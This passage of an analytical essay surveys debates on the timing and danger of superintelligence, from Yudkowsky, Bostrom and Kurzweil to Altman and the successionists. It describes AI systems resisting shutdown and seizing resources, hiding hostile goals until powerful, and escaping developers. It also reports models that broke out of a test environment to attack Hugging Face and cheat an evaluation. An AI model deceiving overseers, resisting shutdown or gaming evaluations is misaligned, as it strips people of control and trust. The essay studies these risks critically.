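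The point about rogue developers is the most persuasive of the four, and Yudkowsky's own plans illustrate it. If American laws became too inconvenient, he expected his project to move to Australia or, if necessary, China. Forcing researchers to work in secret with less money would probably still slow them down, which is the purpose of a ban. The danger is that the technology would eventually be developed by people less fit to control it. How serious this is depends on how easily people can hide the work. Evans's argument is weak when applied to a small team with a few computers, which is roughly what Yudkowsky had in mind by 2001, but stronger when applied to today's leading AI companies, which depend on enormous data centres.

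### Joy's call for relinquishment

Bill Joy, chief scientist of the computer company Sun Microsystems, started from many of the same forecasts but reached the opposite conclusion. In *Why the future doesn't need us* (2000), in the magazine *Wired*, he wrote that his unease began in the autumn of 1998, when he met Kurzweil in a hotel bar during a conference. Joy had himself predicted, in an October 1999 talk called *Technology and humanity reach crossroads*, that by 2029 engineers would be able to build computers a million times more powerful than the personal computers of the time.

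Joy feared that robotics, genetic engineering and nanotechnology could make humans an endangered species. He called for "relinquishment", meaning that people should give up developing the most dangerous technologies and limit the pursuit of some kinds of knowledge. Yudkowsky agreed that nanotechnology might destroy humanity, but he hoped that intelligent machines, which Joy counted among the dangers, would save it.

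Max More, the founder of Extropianism, replied a month later in *Embrace, Don't Relinquish, the Future* (2000). He accused Joy of ignoring the people who had already thought hard about these dangers, and called relinquishment unrealistic. More later proposed the "proactionary principle" as an alternative to the precautionary principle, under which innovators should show that a new technology is safe. The proactionary principle protects people's freedom to innovate, and requires anyone who wants to restrict a technology to consider the harm a restriction would do as well as the harm it would prevent.

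More was right that caution also harms people, such as patients who die waiting for a treatment. His principle works best when people can try something, see what goes wrong and fix it. It is less useful for a technology that might kill everyone the first time it fails, because nobody would be left to learn from the mistake.

Kurzweil conceded more to Joy. In *The Singularity Is Near*, he accepted narrow relinquishment, such as a rule against building machines that can copy themselves in the wild. He rejected giving up whole fields, which he thought would require a totalitarian government, deprive people of cures and drive the work underground. He cited computer viruses as an encouraging example, because defenders have kept them under control. But defenders can repair a network after a virus crashes it and try again, whereas they might get only one attempt against a superintelligence with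 the wrong goals.

### Bostrom's "Astronomical Waste"

Neither side in this dispute had worked out how much delay a gain in safety would justify. Bostrom did so in *Astronomical Waste* (2003), which begins with a seemingly overwhelming case for speed. Our local supercluster of galaxies contains about 10¹³ stars. If each could support ten billion people living about a century, every century of delay in settling them would mean 10²³ fewer lives, or tens of trillions fewer for every second.

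Bostrom nevertheless concluded that people who want to maximise total happiness should put safety far ahead of speed, because galaxies last for billions of years. If civilisation could flourish for a billion years, a one-year delay would lose a billionth of that future. Extinction would lose all of it, so cutting the chance of extinction by one percentage point would save a hundredth of it on average, which is worth a delay of about ten million years.

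This answers anyone who wants to hurry for the sake of future generations, but it does not mean that people should wait ten million years, because the calculation leaves out everything else that might destroy humanity in the meantime. If other dangers carried a 0.1% risk of extinction each year, making AI one percentage point safer would justify a delay of only ten or twenty years, depending on how dangerous the AI was to begin with. Yudkowsky could therefore have accepted Bostrom's arithmetic and still wanted to hurry, because he believed the other dangers were far greater than that.

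Others object that the calculation gives almost no weight to people alive now. All of them would die during a delay of ten million years, and most would die during a delay of fifty years. Someone who thinks we owe more to existing people than to people who may never be born has no reason to accept that trade-off. Bostrom recognised this in 2003, and wrote that utilitarians who count only existing people would need a modified version of his conclusion.

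### Timing for people now alive

More than twenty years later, in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) calculated what would be best for existing people alone. About 170,000 people die every day without superintelligence, so he compared developing it to having risky surgery for a condition that would otherwise be fatal.

In his simplest model, people today have an average of 40 years left. A successful superintelligence would keep everyone's risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old, which would raise their life expectancy to about 1,400 years. If *x* is the chance that it immediately kills everyone, launching it increases life expectancy as long as (1 − *x*) × 1,400 is greater than 40, which is true for any *x* below about 97%. This result depends heavily on the 1,400-year figure. If superintelligence added only 20 years, the limit would fall to about 33%.

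In a second model, people can wait while safety research reduces the risk. The table applies Bostrom's formula to a superintelligence that would have a 50% chance of killing everyone if people launched it today.

| Yearly reduction in the remaining risk | Best delay | Risk at launch |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | none | 50% |
| 10% | 9.4 years | 19% |
| 50% | 3.9 years | 3% |
| 90% | 1.7 years | 1% |

The delays are longest when research progresses at an intermediate rate. If progress is very slow, waiting gains too little to make up for the people who die in the meantime, and if it is very fast, people soon have most of the benefit of waiting and can go ahead. In the first row, the model recommends launching immediately despite a 50% chance of extinction.

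Bostrom recommends speed only until developers have a system capable of becoming superintelligent. He thinks they should then pause for months or a few years before full deployment, advice he sums up as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". He expects safety research to progress fastest just after developers reach that point, because they can then test the real system. He warns that a badly designed pause could move the work to less cooperative states or to militaries, much as Yudkowsky warned in 1999. But he thinks a company with a clear lead could slow down on its own with fewer of these dangers.

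The change from 2003 comes mainly from which people Bostrom counts, and he says his analysis doesn't support any particular policy. In a LessWrong discussion of the paper, *Optimal timing for superintelligence*, a commenter who appears to be Bostrom says he would not endorse this stance all things considered.

In *Full speed ahead!*, the Swedish mathematician Olle Haggstrom was not satisfied by such caveats. He objected that the paper ignores how much living people care about future generations, and that hardly anyone would accept even a 1% chance of dying in an AI catastrophe in 2030 for the prospect of living to 1,000. Bostrom allows for some aversion to risk, but far less than this. Haggstrom also pointed out that the paper doesn't mention consent, and argued that nobody should launch a superintelligence unless a solid majority of the world's population agrees. This seems right, because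 a patient decides whether to have surgery, whereas a few developers would be deciding for everyone. Another worry is that Binder's model implies that selfish people who value their own survival should accept even greater risks than would be best for humanity.

Bostrom's advice also requires that developers be able to stop at some point. Yudkowsky's 2000 plan had no such point, because he expected a seed AI to pass through the human level too quickly for anyone to study it there. If he was right about the speed of takeoff, developers would have to do nearly all the safety work before they had the system they most needed to test, and rushing to build that system would leave them less time for this work.

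## The view that self-improving AI will probably kill everyone

The best-known advocate of this view is Yudkowsky, who had once wanted to build a superintelligence as fast as possible. He gave up that plan in late 2002, and by 2022 he thought humanity was very likely doomed. Throughout, he believed that machines could far surpass people, but he changed his mind about what goals such a machine would have.

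### The belief that intelligence brings ethics

In November 1996, aged 17, Yudkowsky announced his web pages on the Singularity in a mailing-list post, *Sites* (Yudkowsky, 1996). The pages included an "Interim Meaning of Life", which was to reach the Singularity as fast as possible. He assumed that a superintelligence would understand right and wrong better than people do and would act on that understanding.

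By 1997 he had turned this assumption into an argument, which Yudkowsky, in *The Sheer Folly of Callow Youth*, later reconstructed from memory:

1. Either life has a meaning or it doesn't.
2. If it doesn't, all outcomes are worth the same, and it makes no difference whether anyone builds a superintelligence.
3. If it does, people have failed to discover the meaning, and a superintelligence could find it for them.
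4. Building a superintelligence is therefore the right thing to do, if anything is.

*Singularity Analysis* (Yudkowsky, 1998) argued that the possibility of a meaningless life "cancels out". If *p* is the chance that life is meaningless, and building a superintelligence gains *G* if it isn't, the expected gain is (1 − *p*) × *G*, which is positive unless *p* is exactly 1. The argument also seemed to deal with the risk of extinction, because if a superintelligence wiped out humanity, either that was the right thing to do or nothing was.

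The argument leaves out a third case, in which human life matters to humans but no reasoning would make every possible mind care about it. If this case has probability *q*, and a superintelligence would then destroy something worth *L*, the expected gain becomes (1 − *p* − *q*) × *G* − *q* × *L*. If *G* and *L* are both 100, *p* is 0.2 and *q* is 0.5, the expected gain is −20. Yudkowsky diagnosed his own mistake as thinking of "should" as a force that would bind any mind that worked out what it should do.

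He had doubts about human survival well before he saw this mistake. In *Singularity, Breaker of Dreams* (Yudkowsky, 1998), he still felt sure that superintelligences would be ethical, but he no longer assumed that their ethics would stop them from taking people apart for their atoms. He added that his dedication would hardly change if the probabilities varied between 0% and 90%.

### Friendly AI

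Yudkowsky began working on safety in 2000 to fix what he thought was a small hole in his theory. In *That Tiny Note of Discord*, he recalls thinking that some people might prefer an AI not to kill them even if life was meaningless. Those people would have a reason to oppose his project and support one that respected their wishes. He also thought of Brian Atkins, who was paying for the Singularity Institute and presumably did not want to die. So he started working out how to give an AI a fallback morality in case it did not find one by logic.

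The result was *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (Yudkowsky, 2001), a document nearly as long as a book. It defines Friendly AI as AI that benefits people and does not harm them once it is advanced enough to make plans in the real world. The definition also covers AIs far beyond that point, because Yudkowsky expected self-improvement to carry them past the human level very quickly. He therefore ruled out any safety measure that relied on the AI having limited intelligence or false beliefs, since such a measure would fail as the AI improved. He also advised designers to assume that nobody could restrain the AI by force, so it would have to want the right things.

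Yudkowsky did not think a simple definition of those things would be enough. In one of his examples, someone asks an AI to solve the Riemann hypothesis, a famous open problem in mathematics, and the AI turns the whole solar system into computers to do it, killing everyone. Anyone who hears this knows at once that the AI has behaved badly. He hoped to build an AI that understood whatever people use to make that judgement. Ideally, it would do the right thing even if all its programmers had described the right thing wrongly.

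In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, Yudkowsky (2004) revised the AI's goal to doing what people would want if they knew more and reasoned better. *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Yudkowsky, Shulman and colleagues, 2010), a later paper from the institute, argues that the AI's designers should not simply copy today's values, since an AI given the explicit values of 1800 might now be fighting to bring back slavery.

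At first this work changed Yudkowsky's theory more than his plans. In *Fighting a Rearguard Action Against the Truth*, he says that in 2001 he still regarded Friendly AI as a contingency plan. He dropped a 1999 idea for a huge open-source project, but still intended to start programming as soon as the institute had enough money. He could admit a 10% chance that he had been wrong, then 20%, and repair his arguments each time without reconsidering the strategy.

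### The decision to stop

Late in 2002 Yudkowsky concluded that the risk he had been willing to take in his 1997 proposals would have killed him. Yudkowsky (2008), in *The Magnitude of His Own Folly*, explains that he had never really believed in the possibility of failure. He had accepted that nanotechnology might wipe out humanity, but thought that if people survived long enough to reach the Singularity, it would be too intelligent to go wrong. He now decided not to go ahead until he knew "positively that the ground is safe". He no longer thought it enough to be more careful than rival projects, because even the best project in the world could kill everyone.

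Shane Legg, who later co-founded DeepMind, objected in a comment on the post. He expected that a group that insisted on solving safety first would lose the race, because it would have a harder problem and fewer methods to choose from. He also thought it would miss important things by working without a concrete design. Yudkowsky replied that developers could not add safety to a finished AI as a separate part: "'Do the right thing' is not a module, it is the AI."

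This reply explains why Yudkowsky would not build the AI first, but it doesn't answer Legg's point about the race, because a careful project protects nobody if a careless one finishes first. Someone who accepts both men's arguments has a reason to want every project to stop, which is the position Yudkowsky eventually reached.

### From research to a worldwide halt

For most of the next two decades, Yudkowsky and his institute tried to solve the problem themselves. His 2008 chapter "Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk" set out the danger in an academic book on global catastrophes. He warned that people easily think they know far more about AI than they do, and might therefore destroy the world by mistake.

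In 2010 the institute did not yet predict disaster. Yudkowsky and colleagues wrote that they did not see it as their job to predict whether an intelligence explosion would go well or badly. They hoped that AI would help to eradicate diseases and reduce the danger of nuclear war. They thought these benefits, and the advantage AI would give to whoever had it, would make a restrictive global treaty difficult to enforce. Instead, they mainly promoted the development of Friendly AI.

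In December 2020 the institute, by then called MIRI, reported that the research effort it had begun in 2017 had largely failed. On 1 April 2022 Yudkowsky published a post announcing that MIRI's new strategy was "death with dignity". The title was an April Fool's joke, but the pessimism was serious. According to a critical response, *Don't die with dignity; instead play to your outs*, Yudkowsky claimed that humanity was very likely doomed, because making an AI's goals match human intentions was extremely hard and nobody had a plan that could plausibly work. He argued that people should therefore try to maximise the log odds of survival.

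The odds of survival are the chance of surviving divided by the chance of not surviving. On a logarithmic scale, a rise from 1% to 2% counts for about as much as a rise from 50% to 67%. Anything that improves the chance of survival also improves the log odds, so using log odds mainly affects how worthwhile a small gain seems when the situation looks hopeless. The critic accepted the aim for the sake of argument but found talk of dying demotivating, and preferred to focus on how humanity could still win.

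In his March 2023 *Time* article, *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough*, Yudkowsky called for an indefinite worldwide moratorium on large AI training runs and wrote that governments should be willing to destroy a rogue data centre by airstrike. Readers discussing the article online pointed out that he was proposing a policy for enforcing an agreement, not asking anyone to bomb a particular building.

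MIRI changed its strategy in the same direction. In its April newsletter, MIRI (2024) said its top priority was now public communication and policy change, although it still supported some technical research. It had become more pessimistic about solving the technical problem in time and, "relatively speaking", more hopeful that governments would agree to halt the most advanced AI development for a very long time.

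In September 2025 Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, MIRI's president, published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which became a bestseller. They argue that if anyone builds a superintelligence with anything like current methods, everyone on Earth will die.

### The argument in five premises

Yudkowsky's mature argument does not require a machine that hates people. He once listed its premises as a challenge to the economist Bryan Caplan, and Caplan (2016) answered them one by one. Across that list, the institute's papers and the 2025 book, the argument has five main premises:

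1. A system can be highly intelligent and have almost any goal.
2. Most goals give a system reasons to gain resources and to avoid being switched off.
3. Training does not reliably produce the goals that developers intend.
4. A superintelligence could defeat human resistance.
5. People would not get a second try.

If all five are true, the first superintelligence will probably have the wrong goals, come into conflict with people over resources, and win, leaving nobody alive to correct its goals.

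### Intelligence, goals and resources

The first premise, which Yudkowsky calls the orthogonality thesis, contradicts what he believed in 1997. Caplan agreed that AIs are not "automatically nice", but found the other statements of the thesis too full of jargon to judge. A philosopher who shares the young Yudkowsky's view could object that a mind clever enough to discover moral truths would feel bound by them. Believers reply that a system could understand exactly what people mean by "right" and still have no reason to do what is right, much as a historian can master the rules of a religion without following them.

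This reply seems sound, but the premise concerns only which minds are possible. Companies train AIs on human writing and try to make them helpful, rather than choosing them at random from all possible minds. The premise does not show how well such training works.

The second premise is known as instrumental convergence. Yudkowsky's usual example is an AI that wants only to make paperclips. It is not hostile to people, but they are made of atoms that it could turn into paperclips. Yudkowsky and colleagues gave another version, in which AIs harvest all the available solar, chemical and nuclear energy for their own purposes and leave too little to support human life. An AI would also have a reason to behave well until it was powerful, because people might otherwise destroy it before it reached its goal. Good behaviour in a test would therefore be weak evidence that the AI's goals were good.

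Yann LeCun, a pioneer of modern AI, objected that the wish to dominate or survive comes from evolution and that machines need not have it. Yudkowsky himself argued in 2001 that selfishness is an evolved trait. But the premise does not assume a survival instinct, because a system that has to stay switched on to finish a task has a reason to stay on, whether or not it cares about itself.

A better objection is that many goals are modest. An AI asked to book a flight gains almost nothing by seizing a power station. The Riemann hypothesis example shows that enormous resources can help an AI with even a narrow request, but only if it pursues the answer with no limit on the resources it uses. The premise is therefore most convincing for systems that maximise something, and Yudkowsky and colleagues claimed only that "many" AIs would tend to do so.

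### Training and intended goals

Yudkowsky and colleagues argued that programmers could not just write down human values, because these are extremely complicated and people cannot discover them all by introspection. They suggested that an AI might learn values by observing people and asking questions. In their book, Yudkowsky and Soares instead stress that engineers grow a modern AI more than they design it, by adjusting billions of numbers until its output scores well, and cannot read its goals from those numbers. They compare this to evolution, which gave humans a taste for sugar because it helped them survive, but humans went on to invent sweeteners with no calories.

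The AI researcher Bill Hibbard had disputed Yudkowsky's view of training years earlier. In 2001 he proposed that designers should train machines to recognise human happiness from faces, voices and body language, and reward them for producing it. Yudkowsky asked in his 2008 chapter whether such a machine would fill the galaxy with tiny molecular pictures of smiling faces. Hibbard answered that by the time anyone could build a superintelligence, it would be easy to build one that could tell a person from a picture. Yudkowsky replied that the problem applied to learning from examples and rewards in general, and that Hibbard could not escape it by appealing to an unspecified better algorithm.

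Hibbard was right that machines' understanding would improve. Today's language models can explain why a galaxy of smiling pictures would not make anyone happy. But a system can understand what its developers want and still pursue whatever earned rewards during training, just as a salesman on commission may know what his customers need and sell them something else.

The comparison with evolution is also limited, because evolution has no foresight or purpose, while developers can test a system, notice bad behaviour and train it again. This should reduce the errors, although a system that hides its goals might pass the tests. The argument also requires the errors to be fatal, and an AI that cared about people in a slightly odd way might leave them alive and well. Yudkowsky thinks that only a very small share of possible goals would be acceptable, and he compares hoping to get one by luck with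 hoping to win a lottery. Nobody has measured that share for a superintelligence, which makes the third premise the hardest of the five to assess.

### Human resistance and the single attempt

The fourth premise is easy to accept if one system is vastly more capable than everyone else put together. In 2014, six years after his debate with Yudkowsky, Hanson still doubted that this would happen. In a passage quoted in the wiki article *Eliezer Yudkowsky*, he agrees that machines will probably become better than people at almost all mental tasks, but finds it hard to accept a "local explosion" led by one project. If many AIs improved together, people could use some of them to resist the others.

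Yudkowsky has answered that a slow takeoff need not be safer. An AI could hide its hostility while it raised its chance of success from 90% to 99% and then to 99.9999%, and people might notice nothing until it acted. He also thinks people could not rely on a bargain with a superintelligence, because they could not check that it would keep its promises once they could no longer threaten it. These are good reasons not to feel safe just because nothing has gone wrong. But an AI that waits gives people and rival AIs more time to discover its hostility, and Yudkowsky's answer assumes that it could deceive both.

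The last premise is that people could not learn from a fatal mistake. Yudkowsky and colleagues wrote that a self-improving AI might make a million changes to its own code, and that none of them could be allowed to cause a catastrophe. If each change independently had a one-in-a-million chance of causing one, the AI would get through all of them safely only about 37% of the time.

Tim Tyler, another commenter on Yudkowsky's 2008 post, objected that outcomes range from good to bad rather than dividing into pass and fail. He cited a survey from that year that put the risk of such a failure before 2100 at about 5%. Survey answers are weak evidence about an event that has never happened, but his main point matters if the takeoff is soft and people can survive the early failures. Yudkowsky can reply that some system will eventually be the first able to defeat humanity, and that lessons from weaker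 systems may not apply to it. The strength of the premise therefore depends on how much that system differs from earlier ones.

### How far the argument needs self-improvement

The table shows which premises depend on recursive self-improvement, the process behind Good's intelligence explosion.

| Premise | Does it need recursive self-improvement? |
|---|---|
| Intelligence and goals are independent | No |
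| Most goals reward resources and survival | No |
| Training does not reliably produce the intended goals | No, though goals might also change as an AI rewrites itself |
| A superintelligence could defeat human resistance | No, if people can build a superintelligence in another way |
| There is no second try | Partly; rapid self-improvement would leave less time to learn from failures |

The institute's earlier case relied heavily on self-improvement. Yudkowsky and colleagues expected an AI with humanlike research ability to reach superintelligence faster than researchers and governments could prepare for it. They accepted that diminishing returns might slow its progress, but thought spare computing power would let it run many fast copies of itself. They also argued that humans are probably far from the limit of intelligence, because they are only the first species clever enough to build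 a technological civilisation.

Self-improvement also raised the problem of keeping an AI's goals stable as it rewrote itself. The institute was fairly optimistic about this. Gandhi did not want to kill people, so he would have refused a pill that made him want to. An AI that could predict the effects of its changes should likewise refuse any that would corrupt its goals. By the same reasoning, an AI with bad goals would protect them just as carefully.

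The 2025 book relies on self-improvement much less. Yudkowsky and Soares discuss it as one way an AI might become superintelligent, but their main claim covers any superintelligence that people build with methods close to current ones. In the book's fictional scenario, an AI called Sable escapes from its developers and does great harm before it becomes superintelligent. Someone who rejects Good's intelligence explosion could therefore still accept their conclusion, if companies can reach superintelligence with more chips, data and human researchers.

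But the argument is weaker without a sudden explosion. Yudkowsky and Soares need a large gap between the systems developers can safely study and the first one that could kill everyone. Rapid self-improvement would easily explain such a gap. If progress is steady, they have to show that a modest increase in ability could turn a controllable system into an uncontrollable one, or that a hostile system could hide its abilities. Either is possible, but neither follows from the claim that superintelligence would be dangerous.

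### What remained of the founding position

Yudkowsky kept the founding position's hopes as well as its belief in superintelligence. In 2010 he and his colleagues still hoped that the future of intelligence would be much greater than its past. He wants to stop work on superintelligence because he thinks the first attempt to build it would destroy that future.

Yudkowsky reversed his position on speed in 2002, but changed his mind about regulation much later. He had marked both regulation and relinquishment as negative in the policy section of *Creating Friendly AI*. In 2008 he still thought that opponents of regulation were more or less right about the harm it would do, although he now thought his hopes for science and private industry were equally mistaken. Two years later the institute was still doubtful about a treaty. He called for a worldwide halt only in 2023, in *Time*, after MIRI's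 technical work had failed.

His earlier worry that regulation would drive research into secret or to rogue states still applied. His proposal to enforce a moratorium with airstrikes addresses this problem. In his writing in 1999, he was already willing to use force to stop nanotechnology from spreading. The proposal would work only if governments could find the data centres and were prepared to risk a war over them.

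## Members who expect humans to prosper and members who accept being replaced

Many members of the movement reject Yudkowsky's conclusion, but for different reasons. Some expect people to survive the arrival of superintelligence and live far better because of it. Others think machines may well replace humanity, and find that acceptable or even good. Outsiders often confuse these attitudes, because people who hold either one tend to want AI development to continue. Evidence of danger ought to change the first group's forecast, but it might not affect the second group's acceptance of replacement at all, because that is a judgement about what matters.

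### Kurzweil's case that people can manage the danger

Kurzweil is the movement's best-known optimist, but in *The Singularity Is Near* he ranks hostile AI above engineered viruses and nanotechnology as a threat to human existence, and concedes that there will be "no absolute protection" against it. He is optimistic because he thinks defences improve along with dangers. He expected tiny robots, or nanobots, to end the threat from engineered viruses in the 2020s, and AI to end the threat from nanobots.

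Kurzweil took the nanobots seriously enough to calculate how fast they could destroy life on Earth. Living things contain about 10⁴⁵ carbon atoms, and a nanobot might contain a million, so nanobots would have to make about 10³⁹ copies of themselves to use up the supply. That takes about 130 doublings, or three and a half hours at a hundred seconds per doubling. Nanobots travel slowly, so he thought the destruction would take weeks. But an attacker could first spread nanobots thinly around the world and then set off the last fifty doublings, which would take about ninety minutes. Nobody could design a defence in that time, so he wanted "police" nanobots in place beforehand.

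Kurzweil could not extend this scheme to AI. In a question-and-answer piece about the book, he wrote that the protection against a hostile AI would have to be "a yet more intelligent AI". When his imaginary questioner asked what would happen if that one was unfriendly too, he replied that the more advanced civilisation always prevails. This is reassuring only if the friendly AI is the more advanced one.

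His main strategy is therefore to make the AI share human values. He argues that AI will emerge from many separate projects, that customers will accept or reject each small step, and that the technology will end up inside people's bodies and brains. He says it will reflect human values "because it will be us". He recommends that societies practise tolerance and respect for knowledge now, so that their machines inherit these values, though he admits that this is vague.

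Kurzweil also opposes any broad halt. Besides the objections he made to Joy, he argues that the dangerous technologies will come from hundreds of small steps, each harmless in itself, so there is no obvious point at which to stop. He would rather spend tens of billions of dollars a year on defences and speed up the approval of new medicines.

By 2024 Kurzweil had more to say about technical safety. In *The Promise and Peril of AI*, an extract from his book *The Singularity Is Nearer*, Kurzweil (2024) recommends research on getting an AI to report all the relevant information it has, instead of what it predicts people want to hear. He describes himself as "cautiously optimistic". He still relies on the market, though he now calls this only "one hopeful argument". That argument does not fit well with his warning, in the same extract, that military powers have strong incentives to race for superintelligence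 and may neglect safety, because armies don't need customers to accept their products. Customers also mostly judge whether a product is useful to them, not whether it endangers everyone else.

Kurzweil's favourite precedent is nuclear war, which most people around him thought almost inevitable when he was growing up. He takes the fact that it never happened as a sign that humanity can handle superintelligence. But his 2005 book includes President Kennedy's reported estimate that the chance of all-out war during the Cuban missile crisis was between 33% and 50%. If Kennedy was right, the world may simply have been lucky to avoid war.

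Any plan that relies on defences keeping up faces a further problem. In *ASI existential risk*, the physicist Michael Nielsen (2025) argues that the fundamental danger is the power that superintelligence gives people, which makes dangerous technologies easier to create, rather than an AI that escapes control. If ten people a year tried to use such a technology to kill everyone, and defences had a 99% chance of stopping each attempt, humanity would have only about a 37% chance of surviving a decade. Kurzweil wants AI's powers to be "broadly distributed", which would help to prevent tyranny but also increase the number of people able to make such an attempt.

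### Altman's gentle singularity

Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, expects a similar future but describes it more calmly. In his June 2025 blog post *The Gentle Singularity*, he wrote, "We are past the event horizon; the takeoff has started." He called the use of AI in AI research a "larval version" of recursive self-improvement, and imagined robots that mine minerals, run factories and build more robots. But he thought the 2030s might not be wildly different in the most important ways, because people would still love their families and swim in lakes. He expected each wonder to soon become routine, so that change that looks impossibly steep from a distance would feel manageable to those living through it.

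Altman proposed that developers first solve the alignment problem, which he defined as guaranteeing that AI systems do what people collectively want over the long term. They would then make superintelligence cheap and widely available, so that no person, company or country has too much of it. He expected things to go wrong, but thought society was resilient enough to learn and adapt.

Zvi Mowshowitz, a blogger who follows AI closely, wrote a detailed reply to Altman, *The Dream of a Gentle Singularity*. He complains that the plan calls for solving alignment but doesn't explain how. He also sees a conflict between the plan's two steps, since AIs that pursue what humanity collectively wants can't also do whatever each user asks. Altman's answer is that society should set broad limits and leave users free within them, but he doesn't explain how billions of people would agree on the limits.

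Mowshowitz's strongest objection is that people can adapt to a change only if it leaves them alive and with something to offer. They adapted to the Industrial Revolution, but nobody can adapt to being beheaded. Altman had already argued that people will keep one advantage over machines, because they are "hard-wired" to care about other people. This preference could preserve work for nurses, musicians and chess players, but it would not keep humans in charge, because a society can value human company and still leave every important decision to machines.

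A year later Altman was more confident. He said on a podcast in July 2026 that "we are now, like, in the singularity" and that superintelligence would be "hugely positive" (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *Sam Altman thinks the singularity is already here*). The previous week OpenAI had been dealing with the news that its models had broken out of a test environment and attacked the AI platform Hugging Face to cheat on an evaluation. Brian Jackson, an analyst whom Quiroz-Gutierrez interviewed, thought this fell short of a singularity because the models were pursuing a task that people had set and OpenAI could still shut them down. But Altman's plan could go wrong even if machines have no goals of their own, because it requires a guarantee that AI systems do what people want, and the attack showed that OpenAI did not yet have one.

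### Wood's singularitarian stance

David Wood, a British futurist who chairs the discussion group London Futurists, has the word "singularitarian" on his business card. He explains the term in Transpolitica's *The Singularitarian Stance*, a chapter of his book *The Singularity Principles*. He believes that AGI is possible, may arrive within a few decades, and will be very hard to control. He thinks the result could be "catastrophically dreadful" or "wonderfully beneficial".

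Wood rejects the hope that a superintelligent machine would automatically be ethical. He makes the usual point that clever people are not always good, and he also argues that even if an ideal AGI would protect people, companies may build a flawed one. A company in a hurry might also disable safety mechanisms that it considered too strict. He thinks films such as *The Terminator* mislead people by showing human fighters who outwit a hostile AI. In his view, people have to prevent the damage before anyone builds an AGI, because afterwards they will have no more chance against it than chimpanzees have of displacing humans.

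Kurzweil trusts open markets to produce machines with human values, while Wood wants the world to adopt explicit principles for developing AI. In Transpolitica's *The question of urgency*, he gives three reasons to start on this now. First, AGI could plausibly arrive as early as 2030, although he thinks a date before 2050 is more credible. Second, powerful interests will take a long time to persuade, as happened with climate change, where serious action came decades after the first warnings. Third, the same principles would help people manage other increasingly powerful technologies, such as nanotechnology and biotechnology.

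Wood's points about timing may support stronger measures than he asks for. If AGI could arrive within a few years and agreement could take decades, steering will probably come too late unless somebody also slows the technology down. Someone who shares Wood's view but expects AGI slightly sooner, or has less faith in politics, has good reason to support a pause.

### Whether merging with machines removes the conflict

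If Kurzweil is right that AI "will be us", there will be no separate machine species to threaten humans. Altman argued in a 2017 blog post, *The Merge*, that two species that both want to dominate the planet will come into conflict, so people and machines should become one team. This works only if people can join the machines in time and still matter afterwards.

Even on Kurzweil's own dates, superintelligent machines might exist for years before most people could merge with them, and a hostile machine could act in that time. According to the publisher's description of his 2024 book, AI will pass the human level by the end of this decade, become superintelligent during the 2030s and connect directly to human brains "by 2045". Kurzweil himself expects the first additions to human thinking in the 2030s, but most people might not have them until later.

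Medical caution would widen the gap between people with implants and the newest machines. Kurzweil says that machine intelligence doubles every year, and he complains in his 2005 book that American regulators take five to ten years to approve new health technologies. If an implant took five years to approve, the newest machines would be 32 times as capable as the implant by the time patients received it. After ten years, they would be about a thousand times as capable. If machine intelligence doubled every three months, even a one-year delay would make them 16 times as capable.

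According to a review by Daniel Smith, Kurzweil expects in *The Singularity is Nearer* that people will extend their brains into the cloud. Any implant would then be only a connection, and engineers could improve the machines at the other end without further surgery. People would keep up with the machines, but the biological part of each person would soon provide only a tiny fraction of their intelligence. If the two parts begin equal and the machine part doubles every year, the biological part provides about 0.1% of the total after ten years and about a millionth after twenty.

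Mowshowitz doubts that such a small human part would contribute anything. For a short period after computers overtook the best chess players, a human and a computer working together could still beat a computer alone, but then the human stopped adding anything. A defender of merging could reply that the human part doesn't need to add skill, because its job is to decide what the whole person wants. But then a much less capable part has to direct a much more capable one that is willing to follow, which is the alignment problem within one person. Kurzweil comes close to admitting this when he asks, without answering, where human decisions will be made once people's thoughts are largely nonbiological.

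Merging would also create a conflict between people who merge and people who don't. Altman expects that only "some people" will choose to merge. The rest would share the planet with beings far more capable than themselves, and the fact that those beings had once been human would not help them much. Merging might still be a good way to share the benefits of a superintelligence that was already safe, but it can't make a superintelligence safe.

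### Writers who welcome successors

A person who ends up 99.9% machine has arguably been replaced already. Some writers openly accept humans being replaced, without requiring that they first merge with machines. They call this "succession", in which machines take over from humans as the most capable beings and decide the future.

Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, gave the best-known description of this idea in his 1988 book *Mind Children*. He expected robots with human intelligence to be common within fifty years. People would benefit from their work for a while, but the robots would eventually seek their own fortunes, as children do, while humans "silently fade away". He thought little would be lost, because the robots could remember almost everything about us. He also described an operation that would let a person join them, in which a robot surgeon copies the patient's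 brain into a computer one layer at a time. According to Kurzweil's *Reinventing humanity*, Moravec thought people could not keep up by improving their genes, because biology can never match what engineers will build once they understand how life works.

Hugo de Garis, an AI researcher who tried to build artificial brains, was much less serene. In *The Artilect War* (2005), he predicted that humanity would split over whether to build "artilects", machines with godlike intelligence. Cosmists would want to build them as the next stage of evolution, and Terrans would want to stop them because artilects might exterminate humanity. He expected the dispute to end in a war that killed billions of people. De Garis leaned towards the Cosmists, and said that the prospect of building godlike creatures filled him with "a sense of religious awe", despite the horrors it might bring. He had little faith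 in merging humans with machines. He argued that if a mother added a computer the size of a grain of sand to her baby's brain, almost none of the child's thoughts would be human, and Terrans would regard the child as an artilect that looked human.

Richard Sutton, who won the Turing Award in 2025 for his work on reinforcement learning, comes from academic research rather than the movement's mailing lists, but his position is close to Moravec's. In *The future of AI*, a talk summary, Sutton describes AI as the "inevitable next big step in the development of the universe" and says that people should embrace it with "courage, pride, and a sense of adventure". According to the Schwartz Reisman Institute's *What is the future of AI alignment?*, he told an audience in Toronto that treating powerful AI systems as slaves would be unethical, and that they might eventually become our "successors".

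The effective accelerationists are an online movement that the physicist Guillaume Verdon helped to start in 2022 under the name Beff Jezos. They believe that the laws of physics favour systems that capture and use more and more energy, and that civilisation should follow this tendency as fast as it can. In their statement of principles, they profess "no particular allegiance to the biological substrate" for intelligence and life. Many people who use the label mean something much less radical. The investor Marc Andreessen, for example, argues that slowing AI would lead to preventable deaths, and dismisses the idea that AI might kill everyone. He expects humans to prosper, but wants the same policy as accelerationists who don't mind whether they do.

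### Forecast, approval and help

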